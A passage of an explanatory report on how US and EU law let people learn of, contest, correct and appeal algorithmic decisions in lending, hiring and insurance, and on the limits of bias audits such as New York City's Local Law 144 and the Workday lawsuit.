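### Learning that software was involved

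Colorado's act requires two notices. The firm must give the first before it uses a covered system. Under the text the Colorado General Assembly passed, a prominent public notice is enough, such as a link beside the application form. The second is due within 30 days of a decision with an adverse outcome. The firm must describe the decision and the system's role in it in plain language, and explain the person's rights. It must also offer a simple way to request the system's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data the system used.

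The lender has to give her those further details only to the extent that the developer supplied them. Both companies can withhold trade secrets, but each must disclose that it is withholding something.

The Colorado Department of Law's drafts were more specific. According to Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), the October draft required the second notice to state whether the system had denied the person automatically and whether it had worked from incomplete information. According to National Law Review (2026), the August draft required firms to name every source of personal data on request and trace data from an aggregator back to its origin. That would help someone like Catherine Taylor, whom the Red Cross turned down because of a stranger's record, find where the mistake began. The rules the department adopted in November may differ from both drafts on these points.

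California requires more disclosure before the decision. When it collects the data or earlier, a business has to describe how the system works, which categories of information affect the output, what part a human plays and how it would decide about someone who opts out. After the decision, Zweifel-Keegan explains, people can use a right of access to get details about their own case. A Californian who is refused and doesn't request those details may therefore learn less about the decision than a Coloradan would.

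Federal credit law doesn't require a lender to mention an algorithm. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the lender generally has 30 days from a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses her, it must give specific reasons or tell her that she can request them. If it relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to name the credit bureau, disclose any score it used, and tell her how to get a free copy of the report and dispute errors.

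Colorado accepts this federal notice in place of its own only if the notice also meets the state's requirements. A standard refusal letter doesn't describe a model's role, so a Colorado lender will probably have to add a few sentences about it.

### What counts as a reason

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses an applicant to give the principal reasons. It is not enough to say that she "did not meet our standards", which would be true of every refusal, or that she failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help her.

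For scored applications, the commentary describes an acceptable way to find those reasons. The lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who scored at or just above the cut-off. The principal reasons are the factors on which her points are furthest below that average.

Colorado's statute requires firms to disclose the system's role in the decision but doesn't mention the principal reasons for it. The August draft of the rules required firms to give those reasons, and accounts of the October draft disagree. Mondaq reports that the department removed the separate requirement but left the phrase "principal reasons" in several examples. National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) says that under that draft, rejection notices had to include the principal reasons, any score or inference the firm used, and the data behind it. A candidate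 told only that "a manager considered your automated score" knows the software's role but not why her score was low.

In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on how much a firm has to explain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her credit standing as too low. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and she argued that Dun & Bradstreet had given her too little.

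The court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, in a form she can understand. A complex formula would not be enough, nor would a detailed description of every step. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result.

It also rejected a blanket exception for trade secrets. A company that wants to withhold something has to show it to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the applicant's. In Colorado, the company makes that judgment itself and only has to tell the applicant that it withheld something.

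### The smallest change that would alter the outcome

The explanation that the EU court suggested resembles what computer scientists call a counterfactual explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed it for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). The idea is to find the smallest change to the applicant's data that would have produced an approval. If x is her data, x′ a changed version of it, r the score and t the cut-off, the lender has to

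minimize d(x, x′) subject to r(x′) ≥ t

where d measures how far the changed data are from the real data. The lender can search for x′ by running different inputs through the model, so this works even for a model that nobody can read.

Suppose a lender uses only income and debt, both in thousands of dollars, and approves scores of at least 600:

r = 500 + 2 × income − 4 × debt

An applicant who earns $50,000 and owes $10,000 scores 560. She could gain the missing 40 points by earning $20,000 more or by paying off the whole debt.

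Which change is smaller depends on how the lender measures distance. The debt is the smaller change in dollars. But incomes vary more than debts, so $10,000 of debt may be a bigger difference between two people than $20,000 of income. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell suggest dividing each change by how much that fact typically varies. If the typical variation is $20,000 for income and $5,000 for debt, then

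d = |change in income| / 20 + |change in debt| / 5

The income change now has a distance of 1 and the debt change has a distance of 2. If the lender squares the two terms before adding them, the best answer combines both changes.

| How the lender measures distance | Explanation the applicant receives |
|---|---|
| Total dollars | You would have got the loan with no debt |
| Relative to typical variation | You would have got the loan with $20,000 more income |
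| The same, with each term squared | You would have got the loan with $16,000 more income and $2,000 less debt |

All three explanations are true. Under Regulation B's method, the main reason could also be debt. If people near the cut-off earn $54,000 and owe $2,000 on average, the applicant scores 8 points lower than they do on income and 32 points lower on debt. A lender with several correct explanations can pick the one least likely to provoke a complaint, so it would be better to fix the method in advance or give more than one explanation.

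An applicant can't make herself older or undo a past default, so developers can limit the search to facts she can change. This makes the advice more practical but can hide the real problem. Suppose another applicant earns $50,000 and owes nothing, which would give her exactly 600 points, but the lender deducts 40 for a bankruptcy that belongs to someone with a similar name. She would have passed without the deduction, but a lender that lists only changeable facts in its letter would tell her to earn more.

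The advice may also stop working. By the time she earns $70,000, the lender may have raised its cut-off, or her new job may count against her because she hasn't held it for long. As Loi, Ferrario and Viganò point out, this kind of explanation also doesn't show that the rule is justified.

### Scores that teachers couldn't verify

Even a good explanation is of limited use if the person can't check the facts and calculations behind it. The Houston school district rated its teachers partly with EVAAS, a system from the software company SAS that estimated from test results how much each teacher had contributed to students' progress. The district used low scores as grounds for ending teachers' employment. Teachers could see their scores and a general account of the method, but SAS kept its equations and source code secret.

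Their union sued, and in May 2017 a federal magistrate judge ruled that their claim about unfair procedure could go to trial. He pointed out that a score could be wrong because of faulty data or a mistake in the code, and that the teachers had no way to find out. Their expert couldn't reproduce the scores with the access he had. The judge didn't find that the scores were wrong, and he dismissed the teachers' other constitutional claims. He also accepted that SAS could keep its trade secrets, but reasoned that if a public employer's secret algorithm was incompatible with due process, the employer should stop using it to fire people.

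The district settled later that year and agreed not to use such scores to dismiss teachers who had no way to verify them. The case doesn't bind private firms, but borrowers and job applicants have the same difficulty verifying their scores. A counterfactual explanation wouldn't have solved this problem for the teachers, because a teacher who learned she would have kept her job if her students had scored three points higher still wouldn't know whether the system had attributed the right students to her.

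The district had also warned that correcting one teacher's data would mean paying to rerun the analysis for everyone, which could change other teachers' scores. Any score that depends on comparisons with other people has this drawback. A loan scorecard is easier to correct because correcting one applicant's debt changes only her own points.

### Correcting the facts

Colorado requires a firm to tell the person, on request, how to get the personal data it used in the decision and how to correct anything "factually incorrect or materially inaccurate". The firm doesn't have to correct opinions, predictions, scores or protected evaluations. If the lender's records include a $10,000 debt that the applicant had already repaid, she can have the record corrected, but she can't demand a different score or dispute the prediction that she will default.

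In the two-factor example, removing the debt raises her score to exactly 600. But the act doesn't clearly require the lender to recalculate the score after a correction, so she would be wise to request reconsideration along with the correction.

What counts as a fact isn't always obvious. Suppose software transcribes a job interview, garbles one answer and rates the candidate a poor communicator. The transcript is presumably a factual record that she can correct. The rating looks like an opinion or a score, even though it is based on the garbled answer. The August draft would have let her see such ratings and inferences, but the statute gives her no right to change them.

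The October draft also required firms to pause the adverse outcome, where possible, while they corrected the data. A pause would help an employee who is about to lose her job, but not a refused borrower, because she still wouldn't have the loan.

If the mistake is in a credit report, federal law also lets her dispute the entry with the credit bureau, which usually has 30 days to investigate and must delete or correct whatever it can't verify. The lender doesn't have to reopen her application afterward, so she may have to apply again.

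### Asking a person to reconsider

Colorado's act entitles the person to "meaningful human review", which it defines in a way that addresses several weaknesses research has found in human review. The reviewer must be trained for the task and have authority to change the decision. She must consider the available, relevant primary evidence and must not default to the system's output. She also needs enough information to understand the output's purpose, its limitations and the main factors behind it.

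According to Duane Morris (2026), the August draft added that, whenever feasible, the reviewer should be neither the original decision-maker nor that person's subordinate. The reviewer had to reply with reasons specific to the evidence and couldn't use automated decision-making technology in the review. The October draft allowed outside reviewers as long as the contract protected their individual decisions from the firm's influence.

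The reviewer's response would depend on the complaint. If the applicant suggests the software malfunctioned, the firm might fix the fault and run the decision again. If she says the software considered the wrong factors or lacked relevant information, rerunning it would produce the same refusal, so the reviewer would have to look at other evidence.

A firm has to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". National Law Review reports that the relevant factors under the adopted rules include the potential harm to the person, the cost and technical feasibility of the review, and whether qualified staff are available. A firm that declines on these grounds has to support its decision with specific evidence.

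Cost would be a weak reason for the lender with cut-off B not to offer reviews. If a tenth of its 3,300 refused applicants asked for one and each review cost the lender $50, it would pay $16,500 a year, or about 0.3 percent of its $4.9 million profit. An employer that rejects 100,000 people a year would pay $500,000 on the same assumptions and would have a better argument for not offering reviews, at least for jobs where a rejected candidate has many alternatives.

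The October draft presumed that review was reasonable when a decision severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic human need, such as shelter or required medical care. A firm could rebut that presumption by showing that review was impossible or couldn't change the outcome. The second ground could reward delay, because once a landlord has rented an apartment to someone else, a review can't give it to the person who was wrongly refused.

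Under the October draft, a firm had 30 days to send the adverse-outcome notice, 15 to provide further information about the system, 45 to respond to a correction request and 45 to complete a human review. An applicant who took these steps one at a time could wait 135 days for an answer, even if she replied immediately at every stage.

California lets firms choose between allowing people to opt out of an automated decision beforehand and offering an appeal afterward to a human with authority to overturn it. An opt-out requires the applicant to choose before she knows whether the software would have accepted her. It also requires the business to run a second process, as Taft, Stettinius & Hollister point out, so many firms may prefer to offer the appeal. A business doesn't have to offer either if it uses a system solely to assess applicants' ability to perform in a job or course and the system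 works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination.

| Step | Colorado | California | US credit law | GDPR, for solely automated decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of the algorithm | Before use and after an adverse outcome | Before use | Not required | When the firm collects the data, and on request |
| Explanation | The system's role, within 30 days | How the system used her data, on request | Specific reasons, at least on request | Procedure and principles applied to her data, on request |
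| Correction | Facts, but not scores or predictions | Under the state's general privacy law | Errors in credit reports | Inaccurate personal data |
| Reconsideration | If commercially reasonable | Opt-out or human appeal, with exceptions | Not required | Human intervention and a right to contest |

Colorado's list of rights is fairly complete, but if a lender ignores an applicant's request, her only remedy under the act is to complain to the attorney general. Until 2030, the attorney general generally has to give the firm 60 days to fix a violation before taking it to court. The Department of Law has also said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adjust. Business groups wanted more than this assurance. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected that the statement doesn't bind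 the department later, and asked for at least twelve months to comply.

### What successful appeals reveal about errors

Some of the best public figures on appeals come from Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that cover more than half of the people eligible for Medicare. These plans often require approval before they pay for care. According to KFF, a health policy research organization, insurers decided nearly 53 million approval requests in 2024 and denied about 4.1 million (7.7 percent) in full or in part. Patients and doctors appealed about 11.5 percent of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed about 81 percent of those they reconsidered.

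These figures cover all denials, and they don't show how many involved an algorithm. It is also tempting to conclude from them that 81 percent of denials are wrong. But people who appeal are not a random sample. A doctor is more likely to spend an afternoon on an appeal when she expects to win it. If s is the share of denials that people appeal, a the error rate among those and u the error rate among the rest, then the overall error rate is

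e = s × a + (1 − s) × u

The appeals don't directly measure how many unappealed denials were wrong. Suppose every reversal corrected a mistake and every denial upheld on appeal was right. The overall error rate would then be about 9 percent if all the unappealed denials were correct, about 27 percent if a fifth of them were wrong, and about 98 percent if all of them were wrong. The 81 percent reversal rate is also an uncertain measure of error, since new documents may explain some of the reversals, as with the disability appeals in *Mathews v. Eldridge*.

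Two lenders can also have the same reversal rate and very different error rates. The table assumes that reviewers always reach the right answer.

| | Lender with cut-off B | More accurate lender |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 3,300 | 3,300 |
| Wrongful refusals | 1,600 (48%) | 165 (5%) |
| Appeals by people who would repay | 160 | 82 |
| Appeals by people who would not repay | 34 | 18 |
| Appeals that succeed | 82% | 82% |
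| Wrongful refusals that remain | 1,440 | 83 |

The more accurate lender gets fewer appeals in total, but half of its wrongly refused applicants appeal, compared with a tenth at the other lender. A regulator who saw only the 82 percent figure couldn't tell the two lenders apart.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

The same problem affects the best-known lawsuit about algorithms in Medicare Advantage. The UnitedHealth subsidiary naviHealth makes nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving the hospital. In November 2023, the families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota, alleging that the company used these estimates to cut off payment for nursing-home care against doctors' advice.

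The complaint claims that nH Predict has a 90 percent error rate, because more than 90 percent of appealed denials were reversed. It also says that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal. If those figures apply to denials, about 20 of every 10,000 people denied coverage appeal, and about 18 of them win. These reversals are a reason to investigate the other 9,980 denials, but they can't show how many were wrong.

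UnitedHealth says that the tool only helps to plan a patient's care and doesn't make coverage decisions. In February 2025, the judge dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law displaces them, but let the families proceed with two based on their insurance contracts. Under the plan documents, clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so the families could argue that UnitedHealth broke its promise by letting software make them. The judge didn't decide whether the allegations were true, only that the case could move on to the exchange of evidence.

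### When few people appeal

An appeal can protect only the people who use it. In the example above, the lender with cut-off B reverses every wrongful refusal that applicants appeal, but nine out of ten wrongly refused applicants still go without the loan because they don't appeal. If reviewers often deferred to the software, even more would go without it.

The people who don't appeal may also be the ones who most need to. A patient recovering from a stroke may be too ill to argue with an insurer, and someone with two jobs may have no time to gather pay slips. People who do appeal have to live with the decision in the meantime, so a family that keeps a relative in a nursing home after the insurer stops paying can owe thousands of dollars before the appeal succeeds.

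Simpler forms and clearer letters should lead to more appeals, but a firm can also act without waiting for them. When one appeal shows that a lender's software misreads a certain kind of pay slip, the lender can find and reopen every refusal with the same problem. If 500 refused applicants had such pay slips and only ten appealed, the lender would also reopen the other 490 cases.

A firm could also review a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed. If doctors reexamined 200 of an insurer's unappealed denials and found 80 wrong, the estimated error rate for such denials would be about 40 percent, give or take 7 percentage points. This works better for insurance than for loans, because a doctor can compare a patient's records with the coverage rules, but nobody can tell from a file whether a refused borrower would have repaid.

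When a Medicare Advantage plan upholds its own denial on appeal, Medicare already requires it to send the case to an independent reviewer. The patient doesn't have to request this review, but she does still have to make the first appeal.

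## Audits and other examination from outside the firm

An applicant who appeals a refusal sees only her own case. To find a flaw that affects many applicants, an outsider has to examine many decisions or the system itself.

An audit is a structured check of an organization or system against a standard. *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander, Morley and colleagues, 2021) describes functionality audits, which examine the reasoning behind decisions; code audits, which review the program; and impact audits, which measure how its outputs affect people.

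An ethics-based audit checks whether a firm follows ethical principles that go beyond its legal duties. The firm volunteers for the audit and has to demonstrate that it follows the principles, which publishing a code of conduct alone wouldn't require. But the firm can choose the principles, and may leave out any that its system would fail.

### Who can examine a system

In a follow-up paper, Mökander and Axente (2021) note that people want audits for different reasons. Regulators use them to check whether a system is legal, firms to protect their reputations, and investors, customers and civil rights groups to decide how to deal with a company. The table shows what each kind of examiner can usually access.

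| Examiner | Usually within reach | Usually out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Decision subjects | Their own data, outcome and any explanation | Other people's outcomes |
| Workers' representatives | Members' outcomes and, under the AI Act, notice of high-risk systems at work | The model, and applicants the employer never hired |
| Journalists and researchers | Published documents, some test queries, and data that people or firms share | Confidential data and code |
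| Hired auditors | Whatever the client provides, often scores and outcomes | The vendor's code and training data |
| Regulators | Documents and data they can demand by law, and sometimes code | Records the firm never kept |
| Investors | Financial results and the repayment records of loans they buy | What happened to refused applicants |
| Courts and the parties to a lawsuit | Evidence relevant to the dispute, including code and internal messages | Evidence the judge considers irrelevant, privileged or too burdensome to produce |

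Someone who sees only outcomes may notice that something is wrong without being able to tell why. Derek Mobley, who applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software, got one rejection at about 1:30 in the morning on a weekend. According to Financial Express' *Job application rejected at 1:30 AM*, the hour convinced him that a program was rejecting him. His suspicion was reasonable, but an employer could also have made the decision on Friday and scheduled the email.

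Test queries can reveal the rule itself. Someone who sent invented applications to the lender that scores applicants on income and debt might find that people without debt need an income of at least $50,000 to be approved, and people who owe $5,000 need at least $60,000. Without seeing any code, she could work out that each $1,000 of debt cancels $2,000 of income. However, lying on a loan application to a US bank can be a crime, so she would need the lender's cooperation. Her queries also wouldn't show how many real applicants have such debts, or how often loan officers override the score.

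Data on real applicants fill some of those gaps. An auditor who has their records, scores and decisions can compare how the system treats different groups. If she also knows what happened later, she can count some of its mistakes, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with the hospital's records. She still can't see whether refused borrowers would have repaid their loans.

With the code and the trained model, an outside auditor can check which facts go into the score and whether the program calculates it correctly. To learn why the firm built the program that way, she needs internal documents. They may show that the developer rejected a fairer target, or that managers told staff never to override the score. But these documents can be incomplete or wrong, so she would also want data to check them against.

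An examiner may have one of these kinds of access without the others. A court might order a company to hand over its emails without letting anyone run the model. In the Houston case, the teachers' expert had some access to the scoring system but still couldn't reproduce the scores.

### What an impact ratio measures

Bias audits of hiring software usually rely on a simple calculation that needs only outcomes and the applicants' sex or race. Suppose a tool selects 40 percent of the men who apply and 28 percent of the women. The impact ratio is the selection rate of one group divided by that of the group with the highest rate:

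0.28 / 0.40 = 0.70

Under the four-fifths rule, which US agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence that a hiring practice disadvantages a group. The rule is not the legal test for discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job-discrimination law, has called it "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing the Audits*.

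The ratio doesn't account for the number of applicants. If the tool selects ten of 25 men and seven of 25 women, the ratio is 0.70, and selecting one more woman would raise it to 0.80. A gap this large would occur by chance more than a third of the time even if the tool treated both groups alike. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the same gap in rates would occur by chance less than once in a million times. A large employer can also pass with a gap that is clearly not due to chance. If it selects 40 percent of 10,000 men and 34 percent of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.85, but it selects 600 fewer women than men.

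An audit's result also depends on whether it compares selection rates or refusal rates. If a tool selects 99 percent of men and 90 percent of women, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.91, but the tool refuses women ten times as often.

The ratio also doesn't show who was qualified. If 50 percent of the male applicants and 35 percent of the female applicants meet the job's requirements, and the tool selects 80 percent of the qualified people in each group and no one else, the ratio is again 0.70. In this case, the gap comes from who applied, and someone would have to ask whether the requirements are fair.

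A perfect impact ratio can also hide serious errors. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, 40 of each are qualified, and the tool selects 30 of each, so the impact ratio is 1.0. If 28 of the selected men but only 15 of the selected women are qualified, the tool has wrongly rejected 30 percent of the qualified men and 63 percent of the qualified women.

### The law on unintended discrimination

The ratio matters legally because of disparate impact, the doctrine that a practice can be illegal if it disadvantages a protected group without a good business reason, even if nobody intended it to. Congress wrote this doctrine into federal employment law, but in April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give such cases low priority, and that September the EEOC told its staff to close complaints that rested on disparate impact alone.

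Workers can still sue, and states can enforce their own laws. An Illinois law in effect since January 2026 makes it a civil rights violation for employers to use AI in covered employment decisions if the effect is discriminatory. The law also bars employers from using zip codes as a stand-in for race or other protected traits, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

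### New York City's audit requirement

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has audited it within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results and tell candidates in the city that it uses the tool. The audit must report impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but it doesn't have to report them by age or disability.

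The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer could post a ratio of 0.30 and keep using the tool, though the result might help someone sue under another law.

For tools that give scores, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants, but employers rarely use the median as their cut-off. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and half of each group scores above the median, so the ratio of the women's share to the men's is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 100 scorers and 70 of them are men, then 7% of the men and 3% of the women get an interview, a ratio of 0.43.

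Whether New York City's AI hiring law applies depends on how much influence the tool has. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists three situations in which the law applies: the employer relies only on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. Colorado's threshold is much lower, since an output only has to be more than a trivial factor. The manager who interviews all twelve applicants and gives the interviews more weight than the ranking wouldn't need an audit in New York.

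### Why a missing audit proves little

*Null Compliance* (2024) describes a search by 155 Cornell University students for employers' audit reports and notices to candidates. In the fall of 2023, the students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

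An employer without a posted audit may not use such a tool, may not know about the law, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It may still be looking for an auditor, or have paid for an audit and withheld the result. The documents may also be hard to find, and an employer can legally email the notice instead of posting it. The missing audits therefore don't prove that about 95 percent of these employers broke the law. The study calls the absence of posted documents "null compliance" because nobody outside the firm can tell whether it is lawful or a violation.

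The compliance rate depends on how many of the 391 employers used covered tools, which the researchers couldn't observe. If 40 did, the 18 posted audits would mean that 45 percent complied. If 300 did, the rate would be 6 percent.

Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, a power that *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls "unfettered discretion". Two employers using the same tool can reach different answers if one gives the tool's scores more weight. Of the 26 employers that replied to the Cornell researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City, which may be an effect of the law. Another employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying its tool wasn't covered.

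The audits that employers post may not be typical. Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the Cornell sample were below 0.80. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Declining can make financial sense because the fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, while a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. Federal enforcement is less of a threat now than in 2023, but employers still face the risk of private lawsuits.

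Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits and found that 53 percent had at least one ratio below 0.80. In the earlier collection, 9 of 386 ratios were that low. The two collections may be more alike than these figures suggest, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios. At the earlier rate, an audit with 30 ratios would have about an even chance of including at least one below 0.80.

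### What the audits leave out

Gerchick and colleagues found that 83 percent of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. To see how much this could matter, they calculated the highest and lowest selection rates a group could have if all the unidentified applicants belonged to it. If n people are known to belong to the group, the tool selected s of them, and x applicants are unidentified, the group's true selection rate lies between

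s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

Suppose a tool selects 400 of 1,000 men and 340 of 1,000 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.85. Another 200 applicants didn't state their sex. If all of them were women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 28 percent, if none were selected, to 45 percent, if all were. The ratio could then be anywhere from 0.71 to 1.13. The lower limit fell below 0.80 for 70 percent of the ratios with enough information for this calculation. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the unidentified applicants resembled the others, that share fell to 28 percent.

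The law also allows auditors to combine data from several employers that use the same tool, which can hide a problem at one of them. Suppose a small employer selects 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.50, while a large one selects 360 of 900 men and 360 of 900 women. The small employer could post their combined ratio of 0.95.

An auditor can use test data if there are too few real applicants. About 16 percent of the audit reports did so, and some of those used randomly generated applicant scores, which can't show how the tool treats people.

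### The Comptroller's review

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. In a December 2025 report, the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75 percent of them never reached the department. On one call, the caller was told to complain to the employer she was accusing.

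The department had checked the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, including doubts about auditors' independence. All 32 companies had published an audit, so neither check could find employers that had failed to post a required one.

Accounts differ on whether the department can look for those employers. *Null Compliance* says the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. But *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that the Comptroller found the law permits proactive enforcement. The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to set up a process for finding violations that no one has complained about. Timko and Schmidt write for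 DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, though their account of the main findings matches DLA Piper's.

The department may have become stricter since then. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff, a new research division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Levine can also subpoena employers that have posted nothing to find out which of them have a covered tool, which the Cornell students had no way to do. WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

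### Who pays the auditor

Local Law 144 requires an auditor with no financial stake in the employer or the result. But the employer or the software vendor chooses and pays the auditor, and an auditor who reports bad results may not get next year's contract. In the collection that Gerchick and colleagues studied, three companies had produced more than half of the reports. One auditor stated whether each tool had "passed", and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. The tools may all have been good, the auditor may have been lenient, or clients may not have published the audits their tools failed.

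The city's rules also let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out. A client can take advantage of this by hiring the auditor who asks for the least access and evidence. Even a demanding auditor depends on the vendor, because the employer and its auditor typically can't directly access the vendor's training data or the inner workings of the tool.

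The client usually sees the full audit result, while the public sees a summary or nothing. Gerchick and colleagues also found that employers and auditors often posted each new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results. They recommend that employers submit every audit to the enforcing agency and that the agency publish them all in one place. This would stop firms from removing an embarrassing result after posting it, but a firm could still decide that it didn't need an audit.

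Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat suggest that how auditors are paid affects what they report. Factories there had chosen and paid their own auditors, who regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In an experiment by the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues, the regulator assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. A city could assign auditors to check algorithms for bias in the same way, though rechecking an algorithm would require access that auditors often lack.

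California's Assembly Bill 1405, as drafted in 2025, takes a milder approach. It would require AI auditors to enroll with a state agency before performing audits required by state law, and would let people report misconduct by enrolled auditors. A public register could discourage the worst auditors. But the company under audit would still select and pay its auditor, so auditors would still have their main reason to be lenient.

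Mökander and Axente accept that a company's own staff can audit its systems if they work independently of the normal chain of command. These auditors can often see more than an outsider can, but the company decides whether anyone else learns what they found.

### Published assessments and self-certification

An audit usually examines a system already making decisions. In an impact assessment, an organization tries to predict before launch whom a system could harm and how to reduce that harm. Canada requires its federal departments to publish the results of the questionnaire that sets a system's impact level. If a system is above the lowest level, the department must also have an expert review it, and the department must publish at least a summary of the review. A journalist or an affected applicant can then read the department's answers and object that, for example, losing a benefit for three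 months is not a "brief" effect.

The EU's AI Act relies on conformity assessments, which check that a high-risk system meets the law's requirements before it goes on sale. For most uses listed in Annex III, including hiring and credit scoring, the developer, which the act calls the provider, does the assessment itself. Among the Annex III uses, only some biometric systems need an outside body to take part. The developer signs a declaration that the system complies and registers it in an EU database. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes the act's duties for high-risk systems as "predominantly self-regulatory".

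Once these duties take effect in December 2027, regulators will have more access than the public. They will be able to demand the developer's documentation and data, and its source code if other checks prove insufficient. Lenders will also have to assess how the system affects people's fundamental rights and send the results to a regulator.

Someone refused credit in the EU will be able to find out that the developer declared the credit-scoring system compliant, but not see the tests behind that declaration. In Canada, she could read the government's reasoning about a benefits system but would find no such document for a private bank's system. The EU's approach covers far more of the decisions that affect her, but it depends heavily on regulators asking developers for their documents.

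### A vendor in court

Most of these rules apply to the employer that uses a tool or rely on the developer to check itself. Derek Mobley instead sued a vendor, Workday, in federal court in California in February 2023. He alleges that its software discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled.

Workday replied that it only supplies software and that its customers make the decisions. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims proceed. She ruled that Workday could be liable as an "agent" of the employers that used its software to screen applicants, though not as an employment agency. If other courts agree, a vendor can't avoid discrimination law just by leaving the final decision to its customers.

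In May 2025, the judge provisionally allowed people over 40 to join the age claim as a "collective", a group lawsuit that each person has to opt into. More than 15,000 have joined.

In June 2026, the judge rejected most of Workday's latest motion to dismiss. Workday had argued that California's employment law shouldn't protect people from other states who applied for jobs outside California. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, she let those claims proceed because the applicants now alleged that Workday designed, trained and ran the software from California. ITPro's *The claims in the suit are false* reports that she also kept a claim that the software screens people out using indirect signs of disability, such as gaps in their employment history, but dismissed one about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. None of these rulings decides whether the software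 discriminates. Workday denies that it does and says it tests its products rigorously.

On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the age collective and to refuse the applicants' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Unlike a collective, such a class can include people who never signed up, and Workday says these would cover millions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that the lawsuit concerns three features that two companies built and trained on different data, and that each customer decides whether to turn them on and how to configure them. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people in the age collective.

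This argument has merit, because if each employer configures the software differently, a low impact ratio at one may reveal little about the next, just as a combined audit can hide what happens at a small firm. But the applicants could reply that only a vendor with more than 11,500 customers is able to compare them. An individual applicant doesn't know which features an employer had switched on.

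The lawsuit has already made Workday explain in public filings how its features differ, which no posted audit required it to do. It can also give the applicants' experts access to evidence that a journalist would never get. But more than three and a half years after Mobley sued, the parties are still arguing about who can belong to the group. Companies also often settle such cases, which can leave the evidence confidential.

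### The model that was audited and the model in use

Even a thorough audit describes a system at one point in time. A vendor could update its software a day after the audit, and under New York's law the employer could keep relying on the old result for the rest of the year. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell whether a tool had changed between its 2023 and 2024 audits, because the reports gave no version number. Some of the 2024 reports also seemed to use data from the same period as the 2023 reports, so they couldn't have detected a more recent problem.

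The software can stay the same while its use changes. An employer that raises its cut-off from the top half of applicants to the top tenth may create a gap between men and women that the audit didn't measure. With a language model, the employer can change the written instructions in a minute, and the supplier may replace the model. Mökander and Axente also warn that test conditions may not match real use. They recommend some continuous monitoring of results for systems that keep learning.

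A firm could reduce this problem by recording the version, instructions and cut-off used for each decision, and commissioning a new audit whenever one of them changes significantly. Outsiders would still have to trust the firm's records unless it used cryptography to tie each decision to the audited model.

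## Records and proofs that the stated rule was applied

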